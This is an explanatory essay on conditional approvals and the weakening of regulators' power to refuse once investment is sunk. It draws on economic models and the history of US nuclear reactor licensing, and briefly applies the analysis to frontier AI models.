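# Conditional approvals and interim restrictions in the regulation of high-risk technology

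## What is a conditional approval, and when is it too late to refuse?

A conditional approval lets an applicant go ahead with a project before showing that it can meet all the requirements on which the approval depends. Regulators give such approvals for nuclear reactors, medicines, factories and houses. A reactor builder may pour concrete before the cooling system has been built and tested. A drug company may sell a medicine for a deadly disease while it still runs the trial that will determine whether the medicine helps patients live longer. Some writers want approval rules for artificial intelligence too, and *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for applying them to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

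A check that comes after construction or sale may reveal a problem too late for anyone to do much about it. The regulator then faces a fait accompli, which it accepts because reversing it would cost too much. Whether it can still refuse, restrict or undo the project depends largely on much earlier choices, often made without considering their effect on the power to refuse.

The words for permission overlap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards for nuclear power. Its 2023 handbook, *Licensing Process for the Construction, Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, defines an authorization as written permission from a regulator or other government body to carry out specified activities, and a licence as the legal document that grants it. "Approval" is the everyday word for the same permission. "Clearance" is vaguer, and usually means that an official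 has looked at one aspect or step and does not object. Because usage differs between countries and industries, it is better to judge a permission by what the holder may now start doing and what it still has to prove than by its name.

### Prior and later conditions

A prior condition, which lawyers call a condition precedent, is a requirement that the applicant must meet before it takes the next step. A later condition is a requirement that the applicant may wait to meet until after that step, which is also when the regulator checks it.

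House-building in England involves both prior and later conditions. Under a prior condition, a council may forbid a builder to start work until the two sides have agreed on the drains. Under a later one, it may let the builder put up the house and then check that the promised hedge is there. Central Bedfordshire Council's *Planning conditions* includes some details that need agreement before work starts and others, such as landscaping, that are due before anyone uses or occupies the building.

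Whether a condition is prior or later depends on which activity it restricts. The hedge is a prior condition for moving in, since the council can keep the family out until someone plants it, but a later condition for construction, since the house will be standing even if no one ever does. Similarly, even a rule that a company must satisfy every condition "before operation" lets it finish construction without satisfying any of them.

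Contract lawyers use a similar term, "condition subsequent", for something different. Trans-Lex's *IV.6.10*, an entry in an online collection of principles of commercial law, defines it as a condition whose occurrence ends a right. When a later condition of an approval is not met, the permission rarely ends automatically. It usually stays in force until an official decides to suspend or revoke it, and that official has to deal with the consequences.

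*Use of planning conditions* (2014), the British government's guidance for English councils, reserves conditions that block all work for matters so fundamental that the council would otherwise have to refuse the whole permission. That seems the right test for deciding which requirements must be met first, but the surrounding rules limit the council's control. A council generally needs the applicant's written agreement before it imposes such a condition, and if the applicant objects, the council must drop it, negotiate a substitute or refuse permission outright. Where a condition requires the council to approve further details and it takes too long, the developer can in many cases serve a notice, after which the details count as approved if the council still does not respond. This is meant to spare developers delay when they are about to start on site or have already started.

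### Why regulators do not simply wait

The government says in the same guidance that conditions let development proceed where the council would otherwise have had to refuse it. So councils often impose a condition instead of refusing, and when the condition fails, the original reason for refusing applies again after the building has gone up.

Regulators take that risk partly because some evidence can be gathered only after a technology is built or sold. Engineers can calculate how a reactor's containment will behave under pressure, but they cannot test it until it is built. Similarly, a drug's rare side effects may not appear until it is on sale, because trials are too small to detect them reliably. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one in four chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). If 500,000 people then take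 the drug, about fifty of them will suffer the side effect.

The British scholar David Collingridge turned this into a general dilemma in 1980. Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

Delay also harms people. Patients die while a useful drug waits for its last trial. Keeping a reactor shut may leave a coal plant running, and Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power caused 13,200 deaths in 2010. The estimate does not show that any particular reactor deserves a licence or would displace coal, but it does mean that a regulator has to count the harm that refusal could cause.

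Late control does not always fail. Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviewed about four decades of experience and found the starkest version of Collingridge's dilemma plainly wrong. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Regulators lost the early disputes but won later ones as the harm became harder to deny and the remedies got cheaper. But he counts this pattern as a success only where there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the environment while the rules catch up. Whether late control can work therefore depends largely on what exactly a project makes irreversible.

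### Four ways past the point of no return

The point of no return is the step after which undoing a project is impossible, or costs far more than refusing it would have. Projects reach this point in different ways, and a single project can reach it in several ways on different dates.

The most familiar obstacle to a late refusal is sunk cost, which is money already spent that cannot be recovered. Little of the money spent on a half-built reactor can be recovered because the reactor has almost no other use, whereas a fleet of lorries can be resold. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge identified large units, long lead times, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure as the features that make a mistake expensive to correct. He called the expense of applying the remedy the "control cost". When nobody could estimate it in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs,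 because less would be lost if the choice proved wrong.

Dependence can build up even where little money is at stake, as when patients organise their lives around a medicine or a town around an employer. Collingridge described how dependence reinforces itself in energy supply, a process he called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand to rise and build extra capacity as a precaution. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand does rise. The forecast then looks correct and cutting back looks reckless, even though the extra supply helped create the demand. Companies and officials whose careers depend on the technology will also defend it.

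Physical and biological changes can be hard to reverse regardless of anyone's budget or habits. Starting a reactor makes parts of it radioactive, so a site that a demolition crew could have cleared before startup needs years of decommissioning afterward. A drug can injure the person who takes it. A modified microbe that escapes and reproduces will keep reproducing after the laboratory has closed.

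Finally, knowledge and software spread. Closing a laboratory does not withdraw the methods it has already published. If an AI company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. The same problem arises if a thief copies the weights from the company's servers. Parson anticipated a similar problem with gene-editing kits, which sold for about $200 when he wrote. He argued that if thousands of hobbyists own such tools, society must either intervene earlier, during research and distribution, or give up and hope.

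Money can fix some of this. A government can close a plant and compensate its investors, which stops the project but shifts the loss to taxpayers. With money and time, it can usually deal with dependence by buying electricity elsewhere, retraining workers, or paying for another drug if one exists. Only some physical changes can be reversed this way. Money can clear a warehouse or replant a field, but it can't bring back a dead patient or remove a microbe from a river. It also can't retrieve knowledge or software that strangers already have. At most, it can pay for some defence against what they do with it.

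### Power, means and will

Recourse is what a regulator can still do when a condition fails. It requires the legal power and practical means to act, and the will to accept the consequences of acting at that point. Parson similarly says that control requires legal authority, technical and administrative capacity, and the ability to build political support. A regulator needs all of these at once, so it can have a strong statute behind it and still have very little recourse.

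Legal power means that the law lets the regulator suspend, restrict or revoke what it granted. The IAEA expects every government with a nuclear programme to provide for this. Elsewhere the power can be weaker. An English council may grant temporary permission as a trial run, but the government advises that a condition requiring a developer to demolish a clearly permanent building after a set period is unlikely to count as reasonable, so a council with doubts about such a building cannot count on removing it this way. A developer who has built in breach of a condition can also apply for permission retrospectively.

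The practical means include inspectors, measurements, a right to enter the site, and something the regulator can actually switch off or take back. Whether there is the will to act depends partly on who decides. The IAEA wants nuclear regulators to be independent of the parts of government that promote nuclear power, but it observes that in some countries a minister, president or prime minister grants the licence. These politicians are responsible for jobs and electricity prices as well as safety.

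Suppose a company wants to build a battery-recycling plant. Before work starts, the regulator has seen only calculations for the filter, which should catch 99% of the lead dust. The regulator lets the company build on condition that the filter passes a test within six months of the plant opening. If the filter fails, the regulator may close the plant.

The filter catches 96% of the dust, so four times as much escapes as the permit allows. The regulator has the legal power to close the plant, which the company's lawyers do not dispute. It also has the means, since its inspectors have the readings and the operators can shut down the furnaces in a day. But closure now would strand a £300 million investment, put 500 people out of work in a town with few other employers, and leave the region's carmakers with nowhere to send old batteries. Refusal at the outset would have cost the company only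 £2 million in surveys and drawings. A better filter will take two years. The regulator extends the deadline twice, the second time asking for monthly reports.

Nobody in this story broke the law or took a bribe. The regulator may even have chosen correctly, given the situation when it had to choose. But it had no recourse that would have worried the company when the company picked the filter. Economists have worked out why a threat of closure loses force once the money is spent.

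If one fact were different, the problem at the plant would instead be that the regulator lacked the means to act effectively. If the lead had already settled in the town's gardens, closing the plant would stop more from arriving but would not remove what was already there. If the permit had required the company only to report the test result, the regulator might have had no legal power to close the plant.

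### Which checks come after which commitments

The obvious remedy is to check before the project is committed. Nuclear regulators do this with hold points, named stages that a project may not pass until the regulator releases it. The IAEA recommends them especially where the next activity is irreversible or would make verification difficult, such as pouring concrete over steel that an inspector needs to see. It distinguishes them from witness points, where inspectors watch an activity but the company can continue without a release.

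Hold points cannot move every check forward, because some tests need the finished object or real users. The sequence is also less tidy in practice than on paper. In a draft revision of its general licensing guide, the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2025), the agency notes that in some countries one stage has started before the previous one was complete. Medicines follow a fairly standard path, with an early-approval route for serious diseases. AI models have no settled order of checks, and developers differ in how much they test before internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. In simplified form, the order runs like this:

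| Project | Check that comes first | Commitment | Check that falls after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Review of the site, the design and the applicant | Construction, from the first nuclear concrete | Pressure tests of the cooling circuit and containment; tests of the safety systems |
| Reactor | Those pressure and safety tests | Fuel loading and first chain reaction | Tests at each step up in power |
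| Medicine | Laboratory and animal studies | First doses in human volunteers | Evidence on safety and dose in people |
| Medicine | Trials showing early signs of benefit | Sale under early approval | Trial to confirm the benefit; reports of rare side effects |
| AI model | Forecasts from smaller or earlier models | The main training run | Capability evaluation: tests of what the finished model can do |
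| AI model | Capability evaluation, in whole or in part | Internal deployment, then public release | Evidence from real use, including misuse |

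## Why does a regulator's threat weaken once the money is spent?

Suppose a plant costs 10 units of money to build and will bring in 12 over its life if it runs, but it also harms people nearby. A regulator that weighs costs against benefits compares the 12 with the 10 plus the expected harm, which is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Without any harm, the plant would be worth 2 to society, so before construction the regulator refuses any such plant whose expected harm exceeds 2.

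Once the plant is built, the 10 is a sunk cost. Closing the plant would sacrifice the 12, so the regulator will close it only if the harm exceeds 12. If dismantling it costs another 3, the harm must exceed 15.

Building and running a plant with an expected harm of 8 would leave society 6 worse off (12 − 10 − 8), so the regulator would refuse it beforehand. Once the plant is built, running it is worth 4 (12 − 8) and dismantling it costs 3, so the same regulator, using the same method and estimate of harm, lets it run. The same is true of every plant with an expected harm between 2 and 15.

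Of the 13 points between those thresholds, 10 come from the construction money and 3 from dismantling. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) model a regulator that allows or blocks a project, such as a merger. If it goes ahead, everyone learns in the first period whether it helps or harms society, and the regulator can then order the company to undo it at a cost of *k*. If the project's effect on society in one period is θ (negative for harm), and the future counts for *n* times as much as the first period, undoing it is worthwhile only if −*n*θ > *k*. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 5, a project that does harm of 1 per period stays in place, although with hindsight the regulator should have blocked it.

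### How a developer gains by building early

If the company collects the whole 12 and suffers none of the harm, it earns nothing when the regulator checks the plant with a harm of 8 before construction, and 2 when the check comes afterward. The company can get the better result just by starting to build before the check, without hiding anything or arguing about the science.

The same thing happens with safeguards. Suppose a repair costs 1 at the design stage but 4 once the plant is built, because workers then have to cut through finished walls.

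| Regulator's decision | Before construction | After construction |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the plant if harm exceeds | 2 | 15, or 12 if dismantling is free |
| Require the repair if it prevents harm of more than | 1 | 4 |

If the plant does harm of 3 and the repair would prevent all of it, the regulator should insist on the repair at the design stage, because society then gains 1 instead of losing 1. After construction, the repair would cost 4, which is more than the harm it would prevent, so the regulator does not require it. The company therefore makes 2 instead of 1 by leaving out the repair.

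This doesn't work for every safeguard. If the repair would prevent harm of 8, the regulator will still order it afterward, and the company will lose 2 on the whole project (12 − 10 − 4). A company that foresees this spends the 1 on the safeguard at the start. But it could also design the plant so that the late repair costs 9 instead of 4, and the regulator would again decide not to order it.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove a version of this last point. If a company can choose how costly its project will be to undo, and the regulator will later do whatever is best at that stage, the company will choose a higher cost than is best for society. Their example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval in 2014 and has since begun integrating the two platforms, making a break-up costlier. The example is suggestive at most, since a company may have ordinary business reasons to integrate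 what it has bought. The theorem also doesn't show that the company will make its project harder to undo than it would have with no regulator, because the company pays for any reversal and so has some reason to keep the cost down.

### Ignoring sunk costs, and refusing to balance

The regulator in the example follows the standard advice to ignore sunk costs, which is why its threshold rises from 2 to 12. To keep the threshold at 2, it would have to count the 10 already spent against keeping the plant open, as if closure could recover the money, and also ignore the cost of dismantling. People who fail to ignore sunk costs usually make the opposite mistake and carry on because they have already spent so much. Better training in decision-making might cure that habit, but it would not change the gap between 2 and 15.

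A fixed safety standard can close the gap, at least in theory. Suppose the law forbids anyone to run a plant with a harm above 2 and gives the regulator no power to weigh that harm against anything else. The threshold is then the same before and after construction, and a company that expects a harm of 8 has no reason to build. But the law also forbids some plants that would benefit society, such as one that brings in 20, does harm of 4 and would leave society 6 better off.

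The harder problem is getting anyone to apply the standard. On the day of closure, applying it to the harm-8 plant makes society 7 worse off than letting the plant run, and the company's lawyers will point this out to the regulator. Officials can grant an exemption or a longer deadline, and legislators can change the standard. The battery-recycling plant also had a fixed standard to meet, and its regulator kept extending the deadline.

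Another way to stop the balancing is to give the company's profits no weight. According to Ottaviani and Wickelgren, competition authorities in most countries do roughly this, because they judge mergers by their effect on consumers. If the company bears the whole cost of undoing its project, such an authority ignores that cost, and the company gains nothing by inflating it. But closing a plant usually hurts other people too, such as the workers and carmakers in the battery example. Where outsiders bear part of the cost, the authority takes that part into account and its threat weakens again. Ottaviani and Wickelgren expect companies to concentrate on raising that part. A company that wants to protect its plant from closure may therefore do better to make the town depend on the plant than to make the plant itself expensive.

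### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, and nobody would if the government could convince people that it would never pay for dams and levees. But people know that the government will find it worthwhile to protect the houses once enough of them are standing, so they build, and the government then builds the levees.

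The government in this example makes the best choice available at every date, and its freedom to do so produces the bad result. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better under rules that bind them in advance. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the bluntest such rule for the flood plain as "no flood relief, period". It adds that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, so long as the government fixes them beforehand. "Close the plant if harm exceeds 2, and otherwise let it run" would be a rule of this kind.

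It is hard to make a rule binding, because a government that can write a rule can usually rewrite it, and the pressure to do so grows with the investment. Justice William O. Douglas of the US Supreme Court remarked on this momentum in a 1961 reactor case. In the flood-plain example, a law against building would avoid the problem because the government would enforce it before there were any houses to protect, and a prior condition on a plant works the same way.

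### What waiting is worth

A regulator may have reason to wait even when it expects a project to do more good than harm. Suppose the plant has a three in four chance of being harmless and a one in four chance of doing harm of 6. Expected harm is 1.5, below the threshold of 2, so building now gives society an expected gain of 0.5. If a study due next year will show which kind of plant it is, the regulator can wait and approve only the harmless kind. Society then has a three in four chance of gaining 2, an expected gain of 1.5. Waiting is better unless the year's delay reduces that gain by more than 1.

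That difference of 1 is the option value of waiting. It exists because construction is irreversible. Once the plant was built, the regulator would let it run even if it turned out to do harm of 6, so learning the truth then would be useless. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A regulator who only compares average costs with average benefits, as ours did at the start of this section, leaves this value out and so approves too much.

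The value of delaying a project depends on what a study can reveal before the project goes ahead. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that work in the tradition of Arrow and Fisher assumes information arrives simply with time. For many projects, it arrives only if someone goes ahead. If only running the plant can reveal the harm, a year's delay costs money and produces no information.

### The case for approving first

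Suppose a new product is equally likely to bring society a net benefit of 4 a year or a net harm of 6 a year. Its average value is −1 a year, so a regulator that could never withdraw it should refuse approval. Now suppose one year of sales will reveal whether the product is beneficial or harmful, and it will stay on sale for five more years unless withdrawn. If it is beneficial, it produces 20 over those five years. If it is harmful, the regulator withdraws it at a cost of *k*. Including the first year's average value of −1, approval is worth −1 + ½ × 20 − ½ × *k*, or 9 − *k*/2, which is positive as long as withdrawal costs less than 18.

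This example is a simple case of Ottaviani and Wickelgren's central result. If a project looks harmful on average and the company wants to go ahead, the regulator should block it only when the cost of undoing it exceeds a certain threshold. That threshold rises if the project will last longer, if its prospects improve, or if the outcomes are more spread out. If the outcomes in the example were +9 and −11, the average would still be −1, but approving first would be worthwhile up to a withdrawal cost of 43. This is a strong argument for early use, and uncertainty strengthens it, although people often treat uncertainty as a reason for refusal. However, the model assumes that a single period of use reveals the truth perfectly and that any harm from that use ends with withdrawal.

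Developers also have more to fear than the plant example has so far suggested. If the regulator closes the plant, the company loses the 10 it spent and pays the 3 for dismantling. If the plant runs, the company makes only 2. For a company that bears its own losses, the plant is therefore worth building only if the chance of closure is below 2 in 15, or about 13%. This means the threat can deter the company even if the regulator probably won't carry it out. The threat is much weaker if the profit is large, if a government has guaranteed the loans, or if the managers who decide to build will have moved on by the time the regulator checks.

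Regulators have reputations to protect. Closing the harm-8 plant costs society 7 today, but if the closure deters two more plants like it, each of which would have cost society 6, it saves 12. A regulator that licenses dozens of similar plants therefore has reason to be strict with one of them. That reason is weaker for a one-off project, or where outsiders can't tell whether the regulator was strict. Ottaviani and Wickelgren observe that anyone can see whether a regulator has reversed an approval, but it is much harder to see what standard it applied in deciding not to.

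Fear of blame also makes regulators cautious before approval. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom others will judge once the facts are known, and finds that such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information. After approval, the same fear could discourage a regulator from withdrawing a product, since doing so may look like admitting that the approval was a mistake.

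The threat of reversal can also improve how a company behaves once it has permission. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's example, two merged companies know how much the merger has cut their costs, but the regulator does not. If the savings are large, the companies can prove it by charging low prices, so they lower prices further than they otherwise would to keep the regulator from breaking them up. This effect, like the deterrence of bad projects and the inflation of reversal costs, leads to fewer reversals. On its own, a low number of reversals could therefore mean either that the threat is empty or that it is working very well.

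The threat of closure can deter a company from building a plant that society could expect to benefit from. Suppose the plant would also give the town cheap heat worth 10, and there is a one in five chance that harm will prove so great that the regulator closes it. Leaving aside any harm before closure, society can expect to gain 7. The company expects to lose 1 (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 13), so it doesn't build. Ottaviani and Wickelgren call this the chilling effect. In their model, the regulator should ideally compensate the company if the project is reversed, and failing that, promise a more lenient review or none at all. But compensation also gives the company less reason to design a safe plant in the first place, which their basic model leaves out.

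Much depends, then, on who receives the benefits. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is tested and then sold. The company pays for tests before launch, and evidence keeps accumulating while people use the product. Under the ideal policy, the company abandons the product if confidence in it falls below one threshold, launches it if confidence rises above another, and withdraws it if confidence later drops below a third. Without regulation the company would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same from a good product as from a bad one.

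The regulator in this model can require approval before launch, order withdrawal afterward, or make the company pay for as long as a bad product stays on sale. If nearly all of a good product's benefit goes to the company, the regulator should keep approval and withdrawal at their ideal thresholds and add liability, so that the company doesn't keep testing products it should drop. If much of the benefit goes to other people, liability does more harm than good, and the regulator should be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal. In a 2021 revision, the three economists apply this to Covid-19 vaccines, whose benefits went far beyond the manufacturers, and favour earlier approval and no liability. But the regulator in their model commits in advance to the level of doubt at which it will order a withdrawal, a promise the plant's regulator couldn't keep.

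Approving first can also discourage companies from investigating harms. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study a regulator that can act only after a product reaches the market, and a company that divides its resources between developing the product and investigating its possible harms. They find that if the regulator chooses the fines, bans and investigations of its own that are best after launch, the company does no early investigation. When expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so discovering harm only gets the company fined. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans a product whose harm is unknown, but revealing the harm doesn't help the company because the fine takes all its profit.

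Figueroa and colleagues would deliberately make the regulator's later decisions somewhat worse to get companies to look for harm. For instance, the regulator could ban a product without proof even when the expected harm is small. Their result concerns products that companies cannot easily modify, and it would matter less where the regulator can demand evidence before launch. It still suggests that a regulator which relies on later checks should leave companies worse off if they don't find out whether their products are harmful.

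These arguments support approving first and withdrawing later under fairly demanding conditions. Use has to reveal something important that neither tests nor waiting would, and reveal it soon, while the harm done in the meantime is small or reparable. Withdrawal must cost little compared with the harm it would prevent, even if the company would like to make it expensive. The company should bear enough of the loss to take the threat seriously, but not so much that it gives up on projects that would benefit others. A product that shops can take off the shelves within a week may well meet these conditions. The plant does not, because by the time anyone learns its true harm, the company has already spent 10 on a plant that can earn 12.

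Later conditions can still be useful for a project like the plant if the regulator can order something milder than closure. It won't close a plant for harm of 8, but it will order a repair that costs 4 and prevents all of that harm. Ottaviani and Wickelgren likewise allow for approval on conditions that the regulator revises as it learns. They warn that a conditional approval is little better than a refusal if its conditions prevent the regulator from learning. An example would be a drug trial too small to detect the side effect in question.

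### When a cap works better than a threat

A regulator can also allow a little use at a time. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), and Joshua Gans, in later work, study how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. As Figueroa and colleagues summarise these models, gradual adoption is often best, though the reason depends on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone learns at the same rate whatever companies and regulators do, so slow adoption keeps exposure low while knowledge builds up. In Gans's model, people learn only if they adopt the technology, so some exposure is necessary to learn anything.

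Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, and may not know what the companies are likely to discover. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across everything a developer might learn. In their model, the developer chooses how far to take a technology and learns privately along the way. It can't reverse development, because some knowledge can't be unlearned, such as how to build a bomb. At any level of confidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best policy is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard cap on development or use, with no extra charge below the cap.

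Because there are no extra charges below the cap, the developer is free to respond to bad news. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator, which is more cautious, would want it to stop too. The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If a technology's dangers are rare disasters, each month without one makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to satisfy the regulator. A tax proportional to use doesn't solve this, because in the worst case the developer's confidence grows just fast enough to make the tax worth paying. The regulator's losses can then grow without limit as the possible scale of the technology increases. A tax that rises steeply enough does protect the regulator, but only because at some point it acts like a cap.

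A cap is the best policy here because development is irreversible, the developer wants to go further than society would, and the regulator cannot tell whether the developer's confidence is justified. Another reason is that the regulator can't make the developer pay in full for the eventual harm, perhaps because the harm comes decades later or exceeds everything the company owns. But the cap also stops a developer whose confidence is fully justified. Planning for the worst case is a choice, too, and a regulator with good information about how a developer learns might do better with a more complicated policy. If the regulator learns too, it should raise or lower the cap, but only in response to its own evidence, not the developer's assurances.

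*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the argument to cases where people learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. The regulator now does best in the worst case by limiting how much use may increase in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that does best in the worst case and is also time-consistent, so the regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway. At every date, the limit is what the regulator would choose if it were running the technology itself with the information it has.

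The regulator in this model avoids the problem of the plant because it never has to close anything. Use cannot go down, so the regulator only decides whether to allow the next increase, and it does so before the increase happens. But the model has no separate construction cost. If a company built the capacity for the next increase before getting permission to use it, the regulator would again face a finished plant with the 10 already spent.

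## What happened when nuclear reactors were licensed in steps?

For decades, American law let a company build a nuclear reactor before the regulator had decided whether the reactor could run. The history of those reactors therefore helps test the prediction that a regulator's threat to refuse approval weakens once the company has spent the money.

### Building at one's own risk

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) asked the US Atomic Energy Commission for permission to build a fast breeder reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. A fast breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it burns. The report from the Commission's safety advisers was noncommittal at best, but in August the Commission issued a provisional construction permit without a public hearing, as the law then allowed.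 The permit allowed PRDC to build the reactor but not operate it. To get an operating licence, PRDC would have to file a final report showing "reasonable assurance" that running the reactor would not endanger the public.

Three trade unions challenged the permit. An appeals court ruled in 1960 that the Commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*.

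The majority held that Congress had intended licensing to proceed in steps, in which a company would get a permit, build the reactor, and then apply again to operate it. To grant the permit, the Commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at this site. Reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve problems during construction that had looked insoluble at the start.

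The unions doubted that the Commission would ignore PRDC's enormous investment when it decided whether to grant an operating licence. The majority replied that PRDC had known all along that it was building at its own risk and might lose everything. Both the company and the government conceded that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment in that decision, and the majority would not assume that the Commission would exceed its powers. Even with a licence, PRDC would have to raise the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each one.

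Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He wrote that "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this momentum to the desire to salvage the investment and to an agency's fear of being responsible for an expensive, useless plant. He also noted the Commission's admission that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant radioactivity.

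In the 1950s, power companies complained to Congress that they might spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to run it, but Congress left the bill unchanged. Senator Hubert Humphrey feared that the Commission would feel pressure to license whatever a company had built. He proposed an amendment to prevent this but withdrew it when the bill's manager in the Senate told him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Justice Douglas took this exchange to mean that the safety decision had to come before construction, while the majority thought it concerned only notices and hearings.

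The ban on considering PRDC's investment protected the public less than the majority suggested. As the plant example showed, a regulator can ignore the money already spent and still be less willing to refuse approval after construction. The law set a fixed standard, "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but officials would still have to decide what counted as adequate after the reactor was built.

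The Commission let Fermi 1 start at low power in 1963 and licensed it for higher power in late 1965. In October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. It took almost four years to find the cause, clean up and restart. The reactor then ran until 1972, when PRDC decided to retire it.

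Both the majority and Douglas could have claimed some support from this accident. The fuel melted while the reactor was well below full power, which is one reason to raise power in stages. But the Commission had decided the reactor was safe enough to run after it was already built, and had missed the fault that damaged the fuel.

### Did the regulator ever refuse a finished reactor?

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and assigned contested cases to panels called licensing boards. In January 1984, one board refused an operating licence for Byron, a two-reactor plant that Commonwealth Edison was building in Illinois. *Midwest nukes tumble, rock industry*, a trade article from the time, called the refusal unprecedented.

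In early 1982, when much of the plant was complete, an NRC team found weaknesses in how Commonwealth Edison's contractors tested and certified their own inspectors. Those inspectors had already approved a great deal of safety-related work, and a poorly qualified one might have missed bad wiring or a bad weld. The NRC had not found any serious defect in the plant itself.

Commonwealth Edison responded by having properly certified inspectors repeat a sample of the checks. They rechecked the work they could still reach from each sampled inspector's first 90 days. The original inspector passed if the certified inspectors agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on things like dimensions and at least 90% of his decisions on how welds looked, which required more judgment. If he failed, they checked his next 90 days, and if he failed again, they checked all the rest of his work of that kind.

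The licensing board refused the licence in January without waiting for the final results, which arrived in February. An appeal board sent the case back in May. It agreed that operation could not be authorised while there was real doubt about the construction, but said the licensing board should have waited for the results before deciding. After further hearings that summer, the licensing board authorised the licence on 16 October, and the appeal board upheld the decision in December.

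The results are in the appeal board's decision, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*. All the sampled inspectors from the three contractors at issue passed the 95% test, but five failed the test on welds. Four had done no later inspections, so the company tested other inspectors in their place, who all passed. The fifth failed again, which led to a check of the rest of his accessible work. The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy judged that none of the discrepancies it evaluated affected safety.

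The plant's opponents found this unconvincing. In *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal*, Cassel and Wright (1984) complained that the programme tested inspectors without regard to how much each piece of work mattered for safety. The programme omitted two of the 11 kinds of electrical work that could have been reinspected, and five of the 48 kinds of piping work. A witness for the opponents also objected that contractors could reinspect their own work and that the new inspectors could see the original findings. Sargent & Lundy, moreover, had designed the plant.

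These are reasonable criticisms of a test meant to show that a plant is safe, though they do not show that Byron was unsafe. The board's refusal led the company to produce much more evidence, and the company also repaired many of the discrepancies. So Douglas was wrong if he meant that an American regulator would never refuse to license a nearly finished reactor. But the refusal lasted only nine months, and the company won by showing that its inspectors were competent, without rebuilding the plant.

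The US federal regulator appears never to have issued a final denial of an operating licence for a power reactor that had a construction permit. Yet some plants, including Zimmer, Midland and Shoreham, never ran commercially as nuclear plants, despite billions of dollars in spending.

| Plant | Progress when it ended | Approximate spending | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer, Ohio | About 97% complete, by its owners' count | $1.7 billion | The owners gave up the nuclear project in January 1984, after the NRC had halted safety-related construction in November 1982 |
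| Midland, Michigan | About 85% complete | $4 billion | The owner stopped work in July 1984 because it could no longer finance the project |
| Shoreham, New York | Finished, and tested at low power | Almost $6 billion | The owner agreed with the state in 1989 to close it, although the NRC granted a full-power licence that April |

At Zimmer, the NRC found serious problems with the quality of construction and stopped most of the remaining work. The "97% complete" figure for the plant included work that the NRC might not accept. When the owners learned that correcting and finishing the plant could cost about as much again as they had already spent, they turned it into a coal plant. According to *Midwest nukes tumble, rock industry*, share prices rose after the owners of Zimmer and of Marble Hill, a plant in Indiana, announced their cancellations. Investors in both cases seem to have cared more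 about future costs than about the money already lost.

Midland's owner also had to correct expensive mistakes, including buildings that sank because workers had not packed the soil under them firmly enough. The plant later became a gas-fired power station. At both Zimmer and Midland, NRC enforcement added to the delays and costs that made the owners abandon their nuclear projects before the NRC had to decide whether to refuse either plant a licence.

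Shoreham comes closest to the situation Douglas feared, because the plant was finished and the federal regulator licensed it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the NRC began requiring workable emergency plans for the areas around reactors. Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate Long Island safely, and both the county and the state refused to take part in planning. In 1987, the NRC changed its rules so that it could judge a company's own emergency plan where local governments would not cooperate. It seems very unlikely that the NRC would have changed the rules when it did if Shoreham and another finished plant, Seabrook in New Hampshire, had not been waiting for licences.

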